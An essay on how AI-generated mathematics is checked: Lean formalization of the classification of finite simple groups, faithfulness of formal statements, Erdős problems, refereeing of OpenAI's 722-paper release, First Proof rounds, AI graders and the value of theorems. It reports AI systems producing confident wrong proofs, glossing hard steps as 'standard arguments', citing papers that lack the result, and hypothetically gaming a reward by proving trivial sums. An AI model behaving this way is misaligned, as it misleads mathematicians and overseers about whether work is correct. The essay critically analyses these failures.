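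The classification of finite simple groups also needs a long list of definitions. A cube has 24 rotations that leave it looking the same. Doing one rotation and then a second has the same effect as one of the 24, and each can be undone, so they form a group. Simple groups are the ones that don't break down into smaller groups, and every finite group is built from them. The classification is the theorem that every finite simple group either belongs to one of 18 infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions, the sporadic groups. The original proof fills about 15,000 pages across more than 500 articles. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) announced a Lean proof of 43.1 million lines that dozens of AI agents produced in 24 days under human direction.

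The statement is in Tau Ceti, a Lean library that AI agents write and review, following plans that people control. The file with the statement imports over 250,000 lines, but Xena estimates that only about 5,600 contain definitions that matter. The proof is some 7,700 times as long, so Brando Miranda's premise that statements are much shorter than proofs holds even here. Reading those 5,600 lines at one minute each would still take more than 90 hours. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the library's definitions of the sporadic groups.

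Even someone who read all the definitions might not know whether they were right. Mathematicians often define a group by a presentation, a list of basic moves and rules for combining them. For example, take two moves, a and b, with these rules:

a² = b³ = (ab)⁴ = 1

The rules a² = b³ = (ab)⁴ = 1 mean that doing a twice, b three times, or "a then b" four times is the same as doing nothing. They define a group with 24 elements, which has the same structure as the rotations of a cube. Changing the 4 to a 5 gives a simple group with 60 elements, and changing it to a 6 gives an infinite group. Lean would accept all three definitions, and a reader can't tell the size of the group by looking at the rules.

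A commenter in the Zulip Chat Archive (2024) thought that defining the sporadic groups in Lean should be easy, since they all have short presentations, but that proving anything about the definitions would be much harder. People had already written a Lean statement of the classification of finite simple groups by 2019. In *Formal Abstract of the CFSG*, van Doorn (2019) explains that this statement used presentations for some of the sporadic groups and allowed an axiom that proves any proposition. The axiom saved work and was harmless as long as people only wanted to state the theorem, but it also let them write the definitions without proving anything about them.

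### When a proof supports a definition

Buzzard argues that the proof in Axiom's code is by far the best evidence that the classification is stated correctly. This is a good argument against some kinds of mistakes, but it doesn't apply to others.

A classification theorem can be provable even when its list contains an error. For example, one simple classification states that every prime below 10 is 2, 3, 5 or 7. If the author mistypes 7 as 9, the statement is false because 7 is missing, so nobody can prove it. If the author instead adds 9 to the list, the statement is still true and provable, but the list is wrong because 9 is not prime.

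Suppose Tau Ceti's definition of a sporadic group accidentally describes some other group. The real sporadic group is still finite and simple, but it is no longer on the list, so the statement is false and a sound kernel won't accept any proof of it. Axiom's proof therefore rules out this kind of mistake, unless another entry on the list includes the missing group.

The proof doesn't rule out an overly broad entry on the list. If the definition of one infinite family accidentally included every finite group, the theorem would be trivially true. A proof that every finite simple group is on the list, which is all the 2019 version of the statement required, does not show that everything on the list is simple. Too strict a definition of "simple" would also weaken the theorem, though Mathlib has a reviewed definition of that word.

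Some made-up numbers show how much the type of mistake matters. Suppose that, before the proof, there is a 10% chance that the definitions contain a mistake, and that 90% of possible mistakes would make the theorem false. The proof eliminates those, so the chance of a mistake falls to

0.01 / (0.90 + 0.01) ≈ 1.1%

If only 10% of possible mistakes would make the theorem false, the chance of a mistake falls only to 0.09 / (0.90 + 0.09), or about 9.1%. Someone with limited time to read Tau Ceti's definitions should therefore start with the infinite families and look for anything too broad.

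The difficulty of Axiom's proof is some further reassurance that no definition made the theorem trivial. If one had, dozens of agents would have had 24 days to find a short proof. They also followed the published argument closely enough to find 34 notable places where they had to depart from it. However, they might have missed a short proof because they were following a plan.

Buzzard's argument is weaker for new results. Mathematicians already knew that the classification was true, so they expected a correct formal statement to be provable and most incorrect ones not to be. They have no such expectation when an AI system proves an open conjecture, and the system may have succeeded because the formal statement was easier than intended. A counterexample provides even less support for the definitions it uses, because looser definitions are easier to satisfy.

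### Solving what Erdős wrote

Comparing a formal statement with the original works only if the original says what its author meant. In December 2025, Google DeepMind ran Aletheia, a research agent based on its Gemini model, on 700 problems of Paul Erdős's that an online database listed as open. Aletheia worked in ordinary prose, so translation into Lean could not cause any errors. As Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) report in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Aletheia's own checker let through 212 answers, and human mathematicians reached a definite verdict on 200 of them:

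| Verdict | Answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 | 68.5% |
| Technically correct, but not an answer to the intended problem | 50 | 25% |
| Correct answer to the intended problem | 13 | 6.5% |

So about four fifths of the correct solutions solved the wrong problem, often a trivial one. More recent systems are much better at finding proofs, but that does not make an ambiguous question clear. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) tested AI systems on 68 open Erdős problems, chosen in advance for their interest and difficulty, and found that a current system could solve some of them without help, with formal proofs.

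Most of Aletheia's misreadings were about conventions, because nobody had given it the database's definitions. For example, the "convolution" of two functions f and g can mean the sum of f(a)g(b) over pairs with a + b = n or over pairs with ab = n. In other cases, somebody had copied a problem wrongly or left out a condition.

Sometimes Erdős himself misstated a problem. Problem 75 asks for an infinite network that needs uncountably many colours to give linked points different colours, but whose large finite parts all contain many points with no links between them. Aletheia correctly solved the problem as worded in the database, which matched a 1995 paper by Erdős. Outside experts then told the team that the paper's wording was itself flawed. For instance, Erdős had left out a limit on the number of points in the network when he posed a stronger version of the question. He had stated the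 problem correctly in 1982 and in another paper from 1995.

Feng and colleagues seem to go too far when they write that formal verification can't help with any of these difficulties. A kernel can't check whether a formal statement matches what Erdős meant, and it would have accepted proofs of all 50 misread problems if Aletheia had written the statements. But if a person who knows the conventions writes the formal statement first, a prover can't choose the wrong kind of convolution. This would have prevented many of the misreadings, though not the one of problem 75.

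Problem 728 needed the same kind of repair. It asks about whole numbers a, b and n, with a and b not too small compared with n, for which

a! · b! divides n! · (a + b − n)!

The question is whether a + b can exceed n by more than a given multiple of log n. As written, it is easy to answer, because if a and b both equal n, the two sides are identical and a + b exceeds n by n, which is more than any fixed multiple of log n for large enough n. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), the paper about Google DeepMind's collection, gives a correction that also requires a + b to exceed n by less than a slightly larger multiple of log n.

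In January 2026 Kevin Barreto announced that Harmonic's Aristotle had a proof of Erdős Problem #728. According to *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026), the problem was stated vaguely on the Erdős Problems website at the time, and nobody was sure what Erdős had intended. Lean could check the proof, but people had to agree on what the problem meant. After a second AI output and some discussion, it became the first Erdős problem that people recognised as solved by an AI system on its own, with no earlier solution in the literature.

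The easy version of problem 124 that Aristotle solved also resulted from a flaw in the wording. The Lean statement contained an unintended extra hypothesis, but *Formal Conjectures* reports that Aristotle's proof did not use it.

Contributors to the collection have fixed 291 unfaithful statements. In 252 of them, the English was clear and the translator got it wrong. In the other 39, or 13%, the source had left a convention unstated or contained an error, so even a perfect translator would have produced some of the faulty statements. These figures don't give the share of all statements that are wrong. Trying to formalize a problem sometimes improves the English. After several attempts to formalize problem 978, for example, conditions missing from the original question were added to the database.

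### Testing a definition

Programmers test a program by running it on inputs for which they know the right answer. Contributors to Formal Conjectures do much the same with definitions, by proving simple facts that should be true if a definition is right. One early definition was meant to pick out polynomials whose coefficients are all odd:

```
def Polynomial.HasOddCoeffs (f : Polynomial ℤ) : Prop :=
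  ∀ i : ℕ, Odd (f.coeff i)
```

Although this definition of a polynomial with odd coefficients looks like a direct translation, no polynomial satisfies it. Lean gives every polynomial a coefficient for every power of x, and those above the degree are 0, which is even. Any theorem about all polynomials that satisfy the definition is therefore vacuously true. Anyone who tried to prove that 1 + x satisfies it would have found the problem at once. The corrected version checks coefficients only up to the degree.

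That test uses an example that should satisfy the definition. Detecting a definition that is too loose requires an example that should fail it. Problem 274 is about splitting a group into non-overlapping pieces that together contain all its elements. The first formal version required only that the pieces generate the group, meaning that every element can be made by combining elements from the pieces. This requirement is much weaker, since two rotations are enough to generate all 24 rotations of a cube. A useful test would have been to prove that some collection that generates a group without covering it does not satisfy the definition.

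Together, 2,144 such tests and 608 basic facts about definitions make up 36% of the collection's statements. People who know both Lean and the relevant mathematics must review each contribution, and some of them use language models to compare the Lean with the source. AlphaProof also tries to prove or disprove the statements. When it succeeds, people inspect the result and usually find that the statement was wrong.

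These precautions don't catch everything. In an audit of 100 statements from an early version, at least 14 were unfaithful. Seven had minor changes of meaning and were at least as hard as the original, four were impossible to prove, and three were too weak. Only half of the 100 were research problems, and many of the rest were simple tests, so the error rate for research problems may well be higher than 14%. The three weak statements are the most worrying, because a prover could prove one and appear to have solved the intended problem.

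Formal proofs of new results can also use statements already in the collection. Formal Conjectures already contained the Jacobian conjecture when an AI system found a counterexample to it, and the formal proof used the existing statement. The same happened with the Hopf problem, about the six-dimensional sphere. OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow also used the collection's statement, changing only details such as names and notation.

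Other projects make statements easier to inspect. *Millennium Prize Problems in Lean 4* comes with tests and copies of the official problem descriptions, so readers can compare the Lean statements with the originals. Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers* lets readers click through from a statement to the definitions it depends on, but warns that people must still check that the statements are faithful.

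The most useful way to test the definition of a complicated object is to prove a substantial known theorem about it. Höhn (2026), in *A constructive ATLAS of finite simple groups in Lean*, builds 15 of the 26 sporadic groups from other mathematical objects, such as codes and lattices, and proves that each is simple and has a specific number of elements. Someone who doubts a definition of the largest Conway group can look for a theorem that the group is simple and has 4,157,776,806,543,360,000 elements. They can check that number against a reference book in a minute, and no other simple group has the same number of elements.

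A test like this has to separate the intended object from similar ones. Two of the infinite families contain different groups of equal size, so Höhn distinguishes them by another property. To test Tau Ceti's sporadic groups, somebody could prove that they have the same structure as Höhn's. Axiom's theorem already implies that each of Höhn's groups matches some entry on Tau Ceti's list, as long as both projects define "simple" the same way. Höhn's collection does not include the other 11 sporadic groups, including the largest, the Monster.

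People disagree about whether using a definition is enough to test it. Tau Ceti's documentation calls definitions formalized by AI "a priori, untrustworthy", and its organisers hope to establish trust by proving more theorems about them and connecting them to other areas of mathematics. Guu (2026) is less optimistic. He worked on connecting two Lean repositories to formalize a conjecture linking the Monster group to functions from number theory, and in *Moonshine Conjecture Formalized* he warns of "semantic debt", which builds up when people reuse definitions whose meaning nobody has checked. He argues that mathematicians will still have to rely on the judgement of maintainers and experts.

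Proving theorems about a definition can help check it, but how much depends on the theorems. A familiar result tests a definition if the result would fail under a wrong one. A new theorem about an AI-written object tests very little, because nobody knows independently whether it should be true. An AI that writes both a definition and its tests may make the same mistake in both, so a person should at least read the tests.

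Guu also points out that a statement's meaning can change after somebody has checked it, because the libraries it depends on keep changing. Tests help with this too. Lean rechecks their proofs whenever someone rebuilds the library, so a test may stop compiling if an update changes what a definition means.

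## How much AI mathematics is not machine-checked, and who grades it

Testing definitions and reading statements help only with mathematics that somebody has put into Lean. AI systems still write much of their mathematics in prose, and somebody has to check those proofs as well as the statements.

### Why AI systems write prose

AI models learn mathematics from text, and far more mathematics is written in prose than in Lean. Even AlphaProof, which works in Lean, learned from far more ordinary code and mathematics than from human-written Lean proofs.

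Gaps in Mathlib also limit what a system can attempt in Lean. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026), a guest post on Xena, reports that the library covers most of undergraduate mathematics, much of graduate school and some research topics. A system working on anything else has to define the missing objects before it can state the problem. Lean's leaderboard for formalization mostly avoids this difficulty, because its problems should need no more than a page or so of definitions beyond Mathlib's.

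In prose, an author can also cite a published theorem in one line. That was enough for the written version of the May 2026 Erdős counterexample, but the first Lean version had to assume the cited theorem.

Companies therefore often find a proof in prose and formalize it afterwards. OpenAI did this with the ten results it published in August. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, a model found the solutions using about $2,000 of tokens, people wrote the manuscripts with its help, and the model then formalized each argument. The Lean release lists twelve main theorems, so a reader can compare twelve statements instead of refereeing 249 pages. But noze notes that the release also lists the theorems' review status as "agent-reviewed", and that peer review had yet to begin.

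OpenAI's gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad was early evidence that a system could do well without Lean. According to a message from that July in the Zulip Chat Archive, the model used no tools, internet or Lean, and had about as much time to think as the students. People had to mark its solutions, while Lean checked those from ByteDance and Harmonic. People also marked the perfect entry from RedNote's language model in 2026. Human marking is practical for six contest problems with known solutions, but proofs of open research problems are much harder to mark.

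### The 722 papers

OpenAI's release of October 6, 2026 contained 722 papers on 372 open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that the company had given an internal model about 4,000 problems. OpenAI claimed full solutions to 63% of the 372 and solutions to special cases of another 27%.

OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. The editors Greiffenhagen interviewed estimated that refereeing a paper takes eight to ten hours on average. At that rate, one referee would need 5,800 to 7,200 hours to review all 722 papers, or roughly three years of full-time work, and nobody is an expert in all the fields the papers cover.

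Published counts of how many papers have Lean code disagree. Four days after the release, Leech and colleagues put the share with a complete Lean certificate at 42%. In November, Xena gave two figures in one post, around 45% of the papers (about 325) and 290 theorems. The second figure is 40% of the release if it counts papers, or 78% if it counts problems, of which there are 372. OpenAI has promised to add formalizations as it obtains them, so any count will go out of date.

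For about 38 of the 290, the Lean code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. The remaining 252 or so are 68% of the problems, or 35% of the papers. So in mid-November, about a third of the problems, or about two thirds of the papers, had no machine-checked proof of the main result.

Paper 194, for example, claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which has been open since 1960. The multiplicity of a point on a shape measures how far the shape is from being smooth there. Lech conjectured an inequality between the multiplicities of two algebraic objects when one extends the other in a well-behaved way. The paper claims to prove the full conjecture, but its main Lean theorem is only Corollary 5.4. Kevin Buzzard calls that "already an impressive achievement" and points out that OpenAI never claimed the code covered the whole conjecture. He suspects the company published while some formalizations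 were incomplete.

Comparator wouldn't detect this mismatch. The Lean statement of Corollary 5.4 is in a folder of challenge files for Comparator, so the tool can confirm that the code proves that statement, but it has no access to the PDF. Someone has to read both to notice that they differ. When Buzzard wrote his post, nobody had systematically run his four tests on the release, though he had no reason to think any would fail.

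The formalized results are still much easier to assess than the others. One paper proved that the zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8, a major step towards the Riemann hypothesis. Levent Alpöge's proof surpassed that result six weeks later. The earlier paper's Lean statement is nine lines long and uses Mathlib's zeta function, and someone outside OpenAI has repeated the check.

Another paper, 62 pages long, concludes that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. Its proof depends on two other new results from the same release, which Leech and colleagues describe as unconfirmed. A referee who found no fault in the 62 pages would still have to check two other papers.

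OpenAI withdrew three papers within a day of releasing them because of a similar dependency. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that two others relied on. None of the three had Lean code. By October 10, another 14 proofs had needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research mathematics.

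Experts could have read very few of the 722 papers in a day, so the three withdrawals do not mean that only 0.4% were wrong. OpenAI did not present all of them as settled. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a guide to the computer science papers, quotes the repository's warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues". Benjamin Friedman, writing in Proofs and Prompts, was troubled that people nevertheless treated the problems as solved on the day of the release, before mathematicians had a chance to check.

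### Nine readers for one proof

Experts can still grade an important prose proof if enough of them set aside other work. In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart, and he conjectured that the number grows only slightly faster than n. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved the conjecture by finding arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) such pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number.

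Nine mathematicians checked the argument. Thomas Bloom, who maintains the online database of Erdős's problems, put his name to the verification. Mentat's *The redemption proof* describes how Bloom had embarrassed OpenAI seven months earlier by pointing out that a model the company said had solved ten Erdős problems had only found published solutions. His support carried some weight. Mathematicians had the word of these experts before anyone completed a Lean proof in June.

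Nine readers is far more than a journal would normally provide for one result. Assigning nine experts to each of OpenAI's 372 problems would take 3,348 readings.

### First Proof

In February 2026, eleven mathematicians tried to find out how well AI systems could do research mathematics on their own. In *First Proof* (2026), they published ten problems from their own work whose solutions they had kept private, and gave everyone about a week to solve them. They set no formal grading scheme and acknowledged that human experts would have to assess the answers.

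When the organisers tried the ten problems on public models, they got a confident proof of each, but only two of the proofs were correct. Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed* describes most outside submissions as "very convincing nonsense". Experts needed days to go through these submissions. Some entrants had talked to their models for the whole week, so the organisers couldn't tell how much of the mathematics came from people.

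OpenAI also misjudged its own entry. Its chief scientist first said that six of its ten attempts were probably correct. Its staff had picked the best of several attempts at some problems, taken advice from experts and used ChatGPT to help verify the proofs. Six days later, in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), the company withdrew its support for the proof of problem 2 and lowered its claim to at least five.

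*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes the next round, held in June 2026, which the organisers graded themselves. They recruited 30 expert referees, three for each of the ten problems. Four AI systems had 24 hours to produce solutions of up to 12 pages each. The organisers replaced the systems' names with animal names and brought the referees together at Harvard for two days. Two or three referees read each of the 39 solutions, and the editors then gave each solution one of four grades, from "essentially flawless" to rejected. Seven of the ten problems received at least one solution that was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. On one problem, about metric geometry, no system made substantial progress.

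Referees repeatedly found that the AI systems wrote out routine steps in great detail and hurried past the hardest ones. Some solutions claimed that a key step followed from "standard arguments", or cited a paper that didn't contain the result. The amount of detail in such a proof is thus a poor guide to how carefully the hard steps were handled. Several solutions to problem 2 copied terminology and even labels from the problem author's earlier paper without citing it. The systems had tried to check their citations, but many bad ones remained.

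The human referees often disagreed as well. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) turned the June solutions into a test for AI graders. It dropped one system, whose proofs were full of errors, and kept only the solutions on which the referees agreed. Of the 29 or 30 solutions from the other three systems, only 16 met this condition, so the referees had disagreed about nearly half, though the exact share depends on how strictly one defines agreement. *RMA* (2026) had at least three experts grade each of the February problems again. It likewise counted a solution as correct or incorrect only if all of them agreed, and otherwise called it inconclusive.

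In the third round, whose results came out on October 14, the organisers penalised systems for wasting referees' time. A solution could score anywhere from −1 to 1, with 0 for a blank. Suppose that a correct proof earns 1, a wrong one earns −1, and a system thinks its proof has probability p of being correct. Its expected score is

p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

so it should submit the proof only if p is more than 1/2. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) explains that this rule makes the burden of reading a wrong proof part of the evaluation. A system can do well only if it has some idea of when it is wrong.

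The same number of referees read each submission as in June. A solution counted as correct if it scored at least 0.5, and *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) gives the results:

| System | Correct solutions out of 10 |
|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7 |
| MerLean | 4 |
| Siege (built on Claude Opus 5.5) | 3 |
| Humanize | 0 |

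Siege left five problems blank, so three of its five submissions were correct. The problems and the scoring had both changed since June, so it is hard to say how much the systems had improved. Grading still took two or three experts per submission, even for problems whose authors already had proofs of 12 pages or less. Most of OpenAI's 372 problems had no known solution to compare with.

### AI systems as graders

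Developers can avoid most of this work by letting another AI system do the grading. *Continual Graph Memory* did this when testing its system, Ansatz, on the October problems. A language model compared Ansatz's results with the published answers. The paper calls these checks "statement-level comparisons and not proof reviews", so a model can pass by stating the right theorem with a bad proof.

*Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a paper about the evaluation platform MathArena, describes BrokenArXiv, a test that makes grading easier. The test asks a model to prove a conjecture that a recent paper has disproved. Any purported proof must be wrong, so the judge doesn't have to find the mistake. It only has to decide whether the model claimed a proof, changed the statement, admitted a limitation or rejected the claim. On 100 sampled responses, an AI judge agreed with a human 95% of the time. The test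 measures whether a model refuses to prove false claims, but it can't be used to check whether a proof of a plausible new theorem is right.

Judging a real proof is harder. *GTBench* (2026) had human experts and an AI judge assess proofs in graph theory, the study of networks, and measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa. If two graders agree on a fraction pₒ of the proofs, and would agree on a fraction pₑ by chance, then

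κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. For example, if chance would make two graders agree half the time and they actually agree 78.5% of the time, κ is 0.57. The benchmark compared two experts with each other and with the judge, on answers that models gave directly and on answers where they first reasoned step by step:

| Graders | κ, direct answers | κ, step-by-step answers |
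|---|---|---|
| Expert 2 and expert 3 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Expert 2 and the AI judge | 0.48 | 0.64 |
| Expert 3 and the AI judge | 0.50 | 0.55 |

The AI judge agreed with the experts about as well as they agreed with each other, but the experts agreed only moderately. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs* (2026) mentions 0.70 as an acceptable level for automated scoring in education, measured by a version of kappa that gives more weight to large disagreements. It adds that olympiads and new research need a stricter standard, with several graders, a written marking scheme and a way to resolve disagreements between graders.

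Agreement on totals can also hide disagreement about the mistakes. The judge passed 82% of GPT-5's direct answers and the experts passed 81%, but GPT-5 was the only model with such close figures. On one topic, the experts attributed the models' errors mostly to making things up, while the judge attributed them to using the wrong algorithm. *GTBench* suggests that the judge has trouble with subtle errors in definitions when a proof is long. On problems about network connectivity, the experts listed incomplete reasoning as one of the two main faults, but the judge did not.

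Whether reasoning counts as incomplete also depends on the reader. *QEDBENCH* (2026) had seven AI judges grade university-level proofs under two marking schemes, one of which allows a proof to skip any step that a specialist would find trivial. An AI judge applying this rule has to distinguish a trivial step from one the author couldn't do, and the June referees caught the AI systems skipping steps that needed an argument. A kernel doesn't have to make this distinction because it accepts no gaps.

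A judge's overall accuracy can be misleading too. The test built from the June solutions has 13 flawed proofs and three correct ones, so a judge that rejected every proof without reading it would be right 81% of the time. The test therefore also records the specific errors the referees found, so that developers can see whether a judge rejected a proof for a good reason. But three correct proofs are too few to measure how often a judge rejects good work.

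### Checking one step at a time

Some researchers use Lean to help an AI judge check a prose proof without formalizing all of it. *FaithSieve* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) looks for the first wrong step, which is harder than deciding whether the whole proof is right.

A checker has to test each step of a written proof separately, because a good prover given the whole theorem in Lean may find its own proof without using the faulty step. Suppose somebody writes "n² is even, so n is divisible by 4, so n is even." The conclusion follows from the assumption, and Lean can prove it, but the middle claim fails when n is 2.

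FaithSieve does this in four stages:

1. An AI model breaks the proof into small moves, and writes down the assumptions and the goal before and after each one, much as Lean's own display does.
2. The model gives each move a suspicion score from 0 to 1. It selects the earliest move that scores above 0.6, along with a few that come before it.
3. For each selected move, it writes out the claim that would have to be true, translates this into Lean and scores the translation's faithfulness. If the score is too low, it revises the translation.
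4. Lean tests the faithful translations, and the model uses the results to decide which step of the original proof went wrong first. A computer algebra program handles simple numerical claims.

The faithfulness score is

S = √(S₁ × S₂) × S₃

where S₁ measures how well the translation preserves the assumptions, S₂ does the same for the conclusion, and S₃ is an overall judgement. All three run from 0 to 1. For example, take the step "n is an odd whole number, so n² leaves remainder 1 when divided by 8". If the translation forgets that n is odd, it keeps only one of the two assumptions, so S₁ is 0.5. With a perfect conclusion and an overall score of 0.8, S is about 0.57. Without the score, Lean could refute the faulty translation and the system would reject a correct step.

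Wang and colleagues tested FaithSieve on 350 olympiad problems and 200 university problems, with labels verified by experts. A judgment counted as correct if it identified the first wrong step in a proof, or correctly found none. Using GPT-5.4, FaithSieve judged 81.4% of the olympiad proofs correctly, compared with 72.3% when the same model judged them directly. On the university proofs, the figures were 84.5% and 75.0%. FaithSieve reduced the number of misjudged proofs from 97 to 65 on the olympiad set and from 50 to 31 on the university set.

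The improvement is substantial, but FaithSieve offers nothing like a kernel's guarantee. An AI model selects which steps to test, so Lean can't catch an error in a step that the model doesn't flag as suspicious. An AI also scores the translations. The method should help least with research proofs about objects that Mathlib doesn't define, because a single step about such an object is as hard to state in Lean as the whole theorem.

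### Whether formalization will catch up

People who expect machine checking to replace human graders can reply that if AI can formalize whatever it proves, nobody will need to grade prose proofs for long.

Taylor's experience is good evidence for this. He took a course on Lean in the autumn of 2025, missed several lectures and thinks he was probably the worst student in the class. In February 2026 his collaborator Jaume de Dios Pont, who had taught the course, suggested that language models could now formalize their papers. Within a month they had formalized two joint papers in Lean. The code was very poor at first and far from easy to produce, but Taylor says that its quality and the process have both improved dramatically since. More than a dozen people in his research community have now verified papers of their own.

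The same group has dealt with missing definitions. Taylor works partly on Banach lattices, a kind of infinite-dimensional space whose elements can be compared in size. David Muñoz-Lahoz used AI to write code and put the subject's core theory into a Lean library within two months. Lukas Liehr had never used Lean before March and has since produced several million lines of it. So a few determined people can make a field ready for formalization in a few months.

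Taylor also formalizes work before it is finished. A paper of more than 100 pages on differential equations usually divides into five or six parts that have to fit together at the end. Checking each part in Lean as he goes lets him take more risks with the next one. Referees can't help in this way because they see only the completed paper.

Results on Lean's leaderboard suggest that ability is growing just as fast. The organisers hoped that most of the problems would be too hard for public models when it opened, and Axiom's prover has now solved 264. Some AI mathematics is now released in Lean first. Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, for example, came out with only a four-page note describing it.

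Most important AI results will probably soon come with formal proofs, at least in fields with a good library. This would save people a lot of work. If someone spent an hour on the formal statement of each of OpenAI's 372 problems, they would finish in about nine working weeks, whereas refereeing the papers would take three years. An hour would be more than enough for a problem about whole numbers, but far too little for one like the Hodge conjecture.

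Taylor's case is also easy because he was checking theorems he had helped to write. He says that about ten hours of classes were enough for him to check confidently that the Lean code matched his papers, but he already knew what each theorem meant, which conventions it used and which special cases to worry about. No human worked out the theorems in OpenAI's papers, so a reader has to learn all of this from the text before comparing it with the code.

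## Whether anyone can check which results are worth proving

After working out what a theorem in OpenAI's October release means, a reader still has to decide whether it matters. Lean's kernel can't help, because it accepts any valid proof, however unimportant the theorem.

### Why validity cannot rank theorems

True statements are easy to produce. Any two whole numbers have a sum, so addition alone provides endless theorems with short proofs. If a developer rewarded an AI system for each theorem it proved and let it choose the theorems, the system could get unlimited reward by proving sums.

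Rewarding only hard problems would not help the developer much, because difficulty is also a poor guide to a result's worth. Tao (2026) gives the example of working out the 10^(10^10)th digit of pi. The digit's position is a 1 followed by ten billion zeros, so no computer could reach it by any known method. Finding the digit would be a remarkable feat but almost worthless, since there is no reason to expect it to shed light on any other question. Tao thinks the vast majority of possible problems are not worth attention. Many have no apparent connection to anything else, and others are too easy or too hard for today's mathematicians to learn anything from trying them.

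Mathematicians also differ over which mathematics is interesting or fruitful, though they broadly agree on what counts as a correct proof, as Tao (2026) notes in *Math 2.0*, the slides for a talk in October. He thinks this agreement helps explain why AI companies put so much effort into mathematics. They can check a proof without running an experiment, and they have a large digital literature to train on. AI systems have therefore improved fastest at the part of mathematics with checkable answers.

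### What makes a theorem valuable

A theorem can be valuable because other proofs use it, or because it links two subjects that seemed unrelated. Its proof may introduce a method that works elsewhere. Some theorems surprise people, and some have applications outside mathematics. Most of the evidence for these kinds of value arrives late:

| Reason to value a theorem | Evidence when it is new | Evidence years later |
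|---|---|---|
| Use in other proofs | results already known to follow from it | the later proofs that use it |
| Linking two subjects | the subjects that its statement mentions | work in each subject that draws on the other |
| A new method | experts' opinion of the proof | other proofs that adopt the method |
| Surprise | predictions that people made beforehand | very little, since people forget what they expected |
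| Applications | guesses | software, devices or calculations that rely on it |

Surprise is the easiest of these to measure early. Before anyone settles a question, experts can say how likely they think each answer is. If they gave probability p to the answer that turned out to be right, a standard measure of their surprise, in bits, is

log₂(1/p)

Kevin Buzzard was already 99.9% sure of Fermat's Last Theorem when Claude formalized it, so his surprise was about 0.0014 bits. All ten possible values of a distant digit of pi seem equally likely, so learning the digit brings about 3.3 bits. If surprise is the measure, one digit of pi is over 2,000 times as interesting as a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

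Use in other proofs is more promising, since software can read off which earlier results each Lean proof depends on. But anyone can inflate a simple count:

```
theorem useful (n : ℕ) : n + 0 = n := rfl
theorem use1 : 1 + 0 = 1 := useful 1
theorem use2 : 2 + 0 = 2 := useful 2
```

The first line proves "useful", the theorem that adding 0 to a number leaves it unchanged. Each later line applies the theorem to one particular number. A program could write a million more such lines, all valid, and "useful" would become one of the most used theorems in the library.

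A better measure would give more credit for use in theorems that matter. One way to define the worth W of a theorem t is

W(t) = v(t) + Σ W(u)/k(u)

Here v(t) is the value people place on theorem t for its own sake. The sum covers every theorem u whose proof uses t directly, and k(u) is the number of earlier results the proof of u uses. For example, if a theorem worth 12 points uses three lemmas, each lemma gets 4 points from it. The million lines about adding 0 pass on no points, because nobody values them.

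Counting uses can spread people's judgements of worth from a few theorems to many others, but the formula still needs people to supply v. Proofs can't be circular, so every chain of uses ends at a theorem that no other proof has used yet, whose score is just its own v. If nobody assigns a value to anything, every theorem in the library scores 0.

Such counts also don't measure the value of a proof's method. Roger Apéry proved that the sum 1 + 1/2³ + 1/3³ + 1/4³ + … is irrational, meaning it can't be written as a fraction of whole numbers. Calegari (2026), in *Mathematics has changed. Let's act like it*, writes that this proof has inspired him for over 30 years, "not because of its conclusion" but because it hints at an undiscovered connection between a family of functions and arithmetic. If somebody replaced Apéry's proof in a Lean library with a completely different one, the theorem would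 keep the same uses and score, but the library would lose what Calegari values.

### Programs that look for interesting mathematics

Researchers have been trying to automate the choice of what to study for 50 years. *What makes a theorem interesting?* (2026) traces the work back to Douglas Lenat's Automated Mathematician of 1976, which scored new concepts using measures of interest that Lenat designed by hand. Siemion Fajtlowicz's Graffiti, from 1988, generated conjectures and discarded any that followed from its earlier ones. If it had already conjectured that a quantity is at most 10, it would discard the conjecture that the quantity is at most 12. Simon Colton's HR, from 2000, scored its ideas on novelty, surprisingness, applicability and comprehensibility.

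Hand-made rules like these remove obvious junk, but a lot of junk can still pass them. Graffiti's rule would reject a weaker version of an old conjecture, but it would let through a guess about the next digit of pi, because that guess doesn't follow from guesses about the earlier digits.

Newer systems try to learn what is interesting instead. *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation* (2025) introduces FERMAT, a training environment in which a program builds a theory by inventing definitions, posing problems and solving them. The number of possible concepts grows very quickly and most are meaningless, so the program has to choose which to develop. A method called EvoAbstract uses a language model to write formulas that score how interesting a concept is, given the theory so far. In elementary number theory and finite fields (number systems with finitely many elements),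 these formulas led to significantly better discoveries than hand-written ones.

People have explored both subjects thoroughly, so anyone can tell whether the program has found something good. *A Matter of Interest* (2025) describes work of this kind as a search for scoring formulas that lead a program to rediscover statements people had already written. Rediscovery is a sensible first test, but a program can pass it by learning the taste of past mathematicians, so passing gives little evidence of how the program would judge an idea unlike any of theirs.

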